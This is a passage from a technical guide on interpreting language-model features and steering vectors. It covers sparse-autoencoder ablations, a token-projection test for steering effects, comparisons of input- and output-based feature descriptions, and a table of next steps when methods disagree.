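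Some concepts shouldn't have a fixed effect on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts each and compared how the logits changed. One group of features helped the model recall which country a city is in. Another group supported operations such as copying an earlier word, where the right output depends on the prompt.

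Of the 10,632 country features with enough data, only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Only 3 of the 239 operation features had a consistent direction. Yet in one autoencoder, removing nine operation features together reduced accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

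"Copies an earlier word" can be a correct description even though no list of promoted tokens would confirm it. The figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency because the comparison covers the whole vocabulary, so a feature that always raises "France" could fail the test if its effects on thousands of other tokens vary. Many features also received no classification, including 159 of the 239. For a probe, we can remove the direction in several dozen prompts and check separately whether the tokens named in the interpretation change consistently.

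### Why a wrong interpretation can succeed

Steering can also work for reasons unrelated to the proposed meaning. A vector usually contains several components, and the one we named may not be the one that causes the effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) examines vectors averaged over prompts and their answers. Part of their effect came from a component related to carrying out the task rather than to what the finished answer looks like. Removing that component reduced steering success by 8 to 22 percentage points.

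According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering with a feature whose decoder direction lies in a dense cluster also activates similar features. If those features promote the target behaviour, less steering strength is needed than with an isolated feature. Comparing two features at a single strength would therefore favour the one with helpful neighbours, regardless of which has the better description.

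*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) states that successful steering does not establish that a feature carries out the high-level computation behind the behaviour. For example, Braun's seven prompt formats produced different vectors, but none steered consistently better than the rest. An interpretation that fits only one of these vectors could still pass a steering test.

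### Removing the effect on chosen tokens

A direction for honesty might change how the model reasons about honesty, or it might simply raise the logits of words such as "true" and "honest". Gupta (2026), in *Liar, Liar*, sets out a test that separates the two. We choose a set of tokens, remove the part of v that acts directly on their logits, and steer with the rest. For one token with unembedding row u, the remaining vector is

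v⊥ = v − (u·v / u·u)·u

For several tokens, we project v onto the space perpendicular to all their rows. The rows should include the effect of the final normalisation, with its learned gains. The result is the share of the steering effect that survives:

ρ = effect of v⊥ / effect of v

If ρ is near zero, the direction probably worked by promoting or suppressing those tokens. If ρ is near 1, it worked mainly through later layers, which can still change the same tokens indirectly. We can't remove the effect on every token, because the rows of the unembedding matrix span the whole space and nothing would be left of v. The result therefore depends on which tokens we choose, and Gupta recommends repeating the test with several sets.

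Gupta proposes the test without reporting results, but Wu, Wang and colleagues ran a version of it on three models, removing the directions of all fifteen tool names from their steering vectors. At the middle layers where steering had the greatest advantage over promoting the tool's name, 92–100% of the successful switches still occurred. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched. The same method therefore produced vectors that influenced the choice of tool at the middle layers but only promoted a name at the last layer, so steering only at the last layer would have given no evidence about how the model chooses.

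*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used token removal to repair a vector that makes models write analogies. At high strength, the original vector made the model repeat "Imagine" endlessly. Removing the directions of the problematic tokens from the vector reduced this repetition by 75–92%, and the model still wrote analogies. The removal shortened the vector by only 1–5%, which the paper takes as confirming that the direction is mostly semantic. The surviving analogies are better evidence for that than the small change in length, which is weak evidence because a small component can have a large effect on the output, as the repeated "Imagine" shows.

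Two controls make ρ easier to interpret. One is to rescale v⊥ to the original length, as Wu, Wang and colleagues did, so that a weaker effect can't be due to a shorter vector. The other is to remove the same number of unrelated tokens. A low ρ could also mean that the part we removed influenced later layers as well as the logits. A high ρ only rules out the explanation that the direction acts directly on the chosen words, and doesn't confirm the proposed meaning.

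### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Whether top-scoring texts or output tokens give the better description depends on what we want to predict. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions that a language model wrote from three sources: a feature's top-activating texts, its vocabulary projection, and the tokens whose logits changed most when the feature was amplified.

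To test a description's predictions about inputs, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For individual units in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on texts passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for those based on vocabulary projections and 74% for those based on measured token changes.

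In the test of predictions about outputs, a model received three sets of texts, one generated while steering with the feature and two while steering with random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Chance is 33%. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on texts succeeded 49.2% of the time, those based on vocabulary projections 56.5%, and those based on measured token changes 54.9%. Surprisingly, the measured changes did no better than the projection, which involves no intervention, although the confidence intervals overlap. Combining the sources gave the best results on both tests in most cases.

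The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features that passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar, and in 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together. One such feature was active on texts about business competition and promoted words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13% the descriptions had no clear relation. A mismatch between a probe's top texts and its token list is therefore not enough reason to reject either one.

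*From Input to Output* (2026) later found that what a vocabulary projection describes depends on the layer. In early layers it often restates the tokens that activate a feature, while in late layers it comes closer to describing the effect of steering. In the middle layers, where researchers often place their probes, neither the activating texts nor the projection reliably described that effect. It is safest to write one description of what raises a probe's score and another of what adding its direction does, and to test each separately.

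### When methods disagree

Two methods can disagree because one of them is wrong or because they answer different questions. The table lists common cases.

| Disagreement | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The top texts share a theme but the token list is meaningless | The layer is too early, or no single word expresses the concept | Try the Jacobian lens, and score texts that vary the theme alone |
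| The token list is clear but the top texts don't fit it | The list came from the activation pattern and the texts from the weights, or the direction's inputs and outputs differ | Interpret both vectors with both methods, then steer |
| The probe is accurate but no small set of features explains it | The autoencoder lacks the concept, or the concept is spread over many features | Score held-out texts with the unexplained part alone, and try another autoencoder |
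| The interpretation changes with the training set | At least one dataset contains a confound | Write texts in which the concept and the confound vary independently |
| The score follows the concept on new texts but steering does nothing | The output doesn't depend on the direction, other components compensate, or the strength is wrong | Vary the strength, remove related directions together, and compare effects prompt by prompt |
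| Steering works but the score doesn't follow the concept on new texts | The direction promotes particular words, or another component does the work | Remove the effect on those words and steer with the rest |
| Steering works on average but backfires on many prompts | One direction fits the behaviour poorly | Measure how well the differences for individual training pairs agree |
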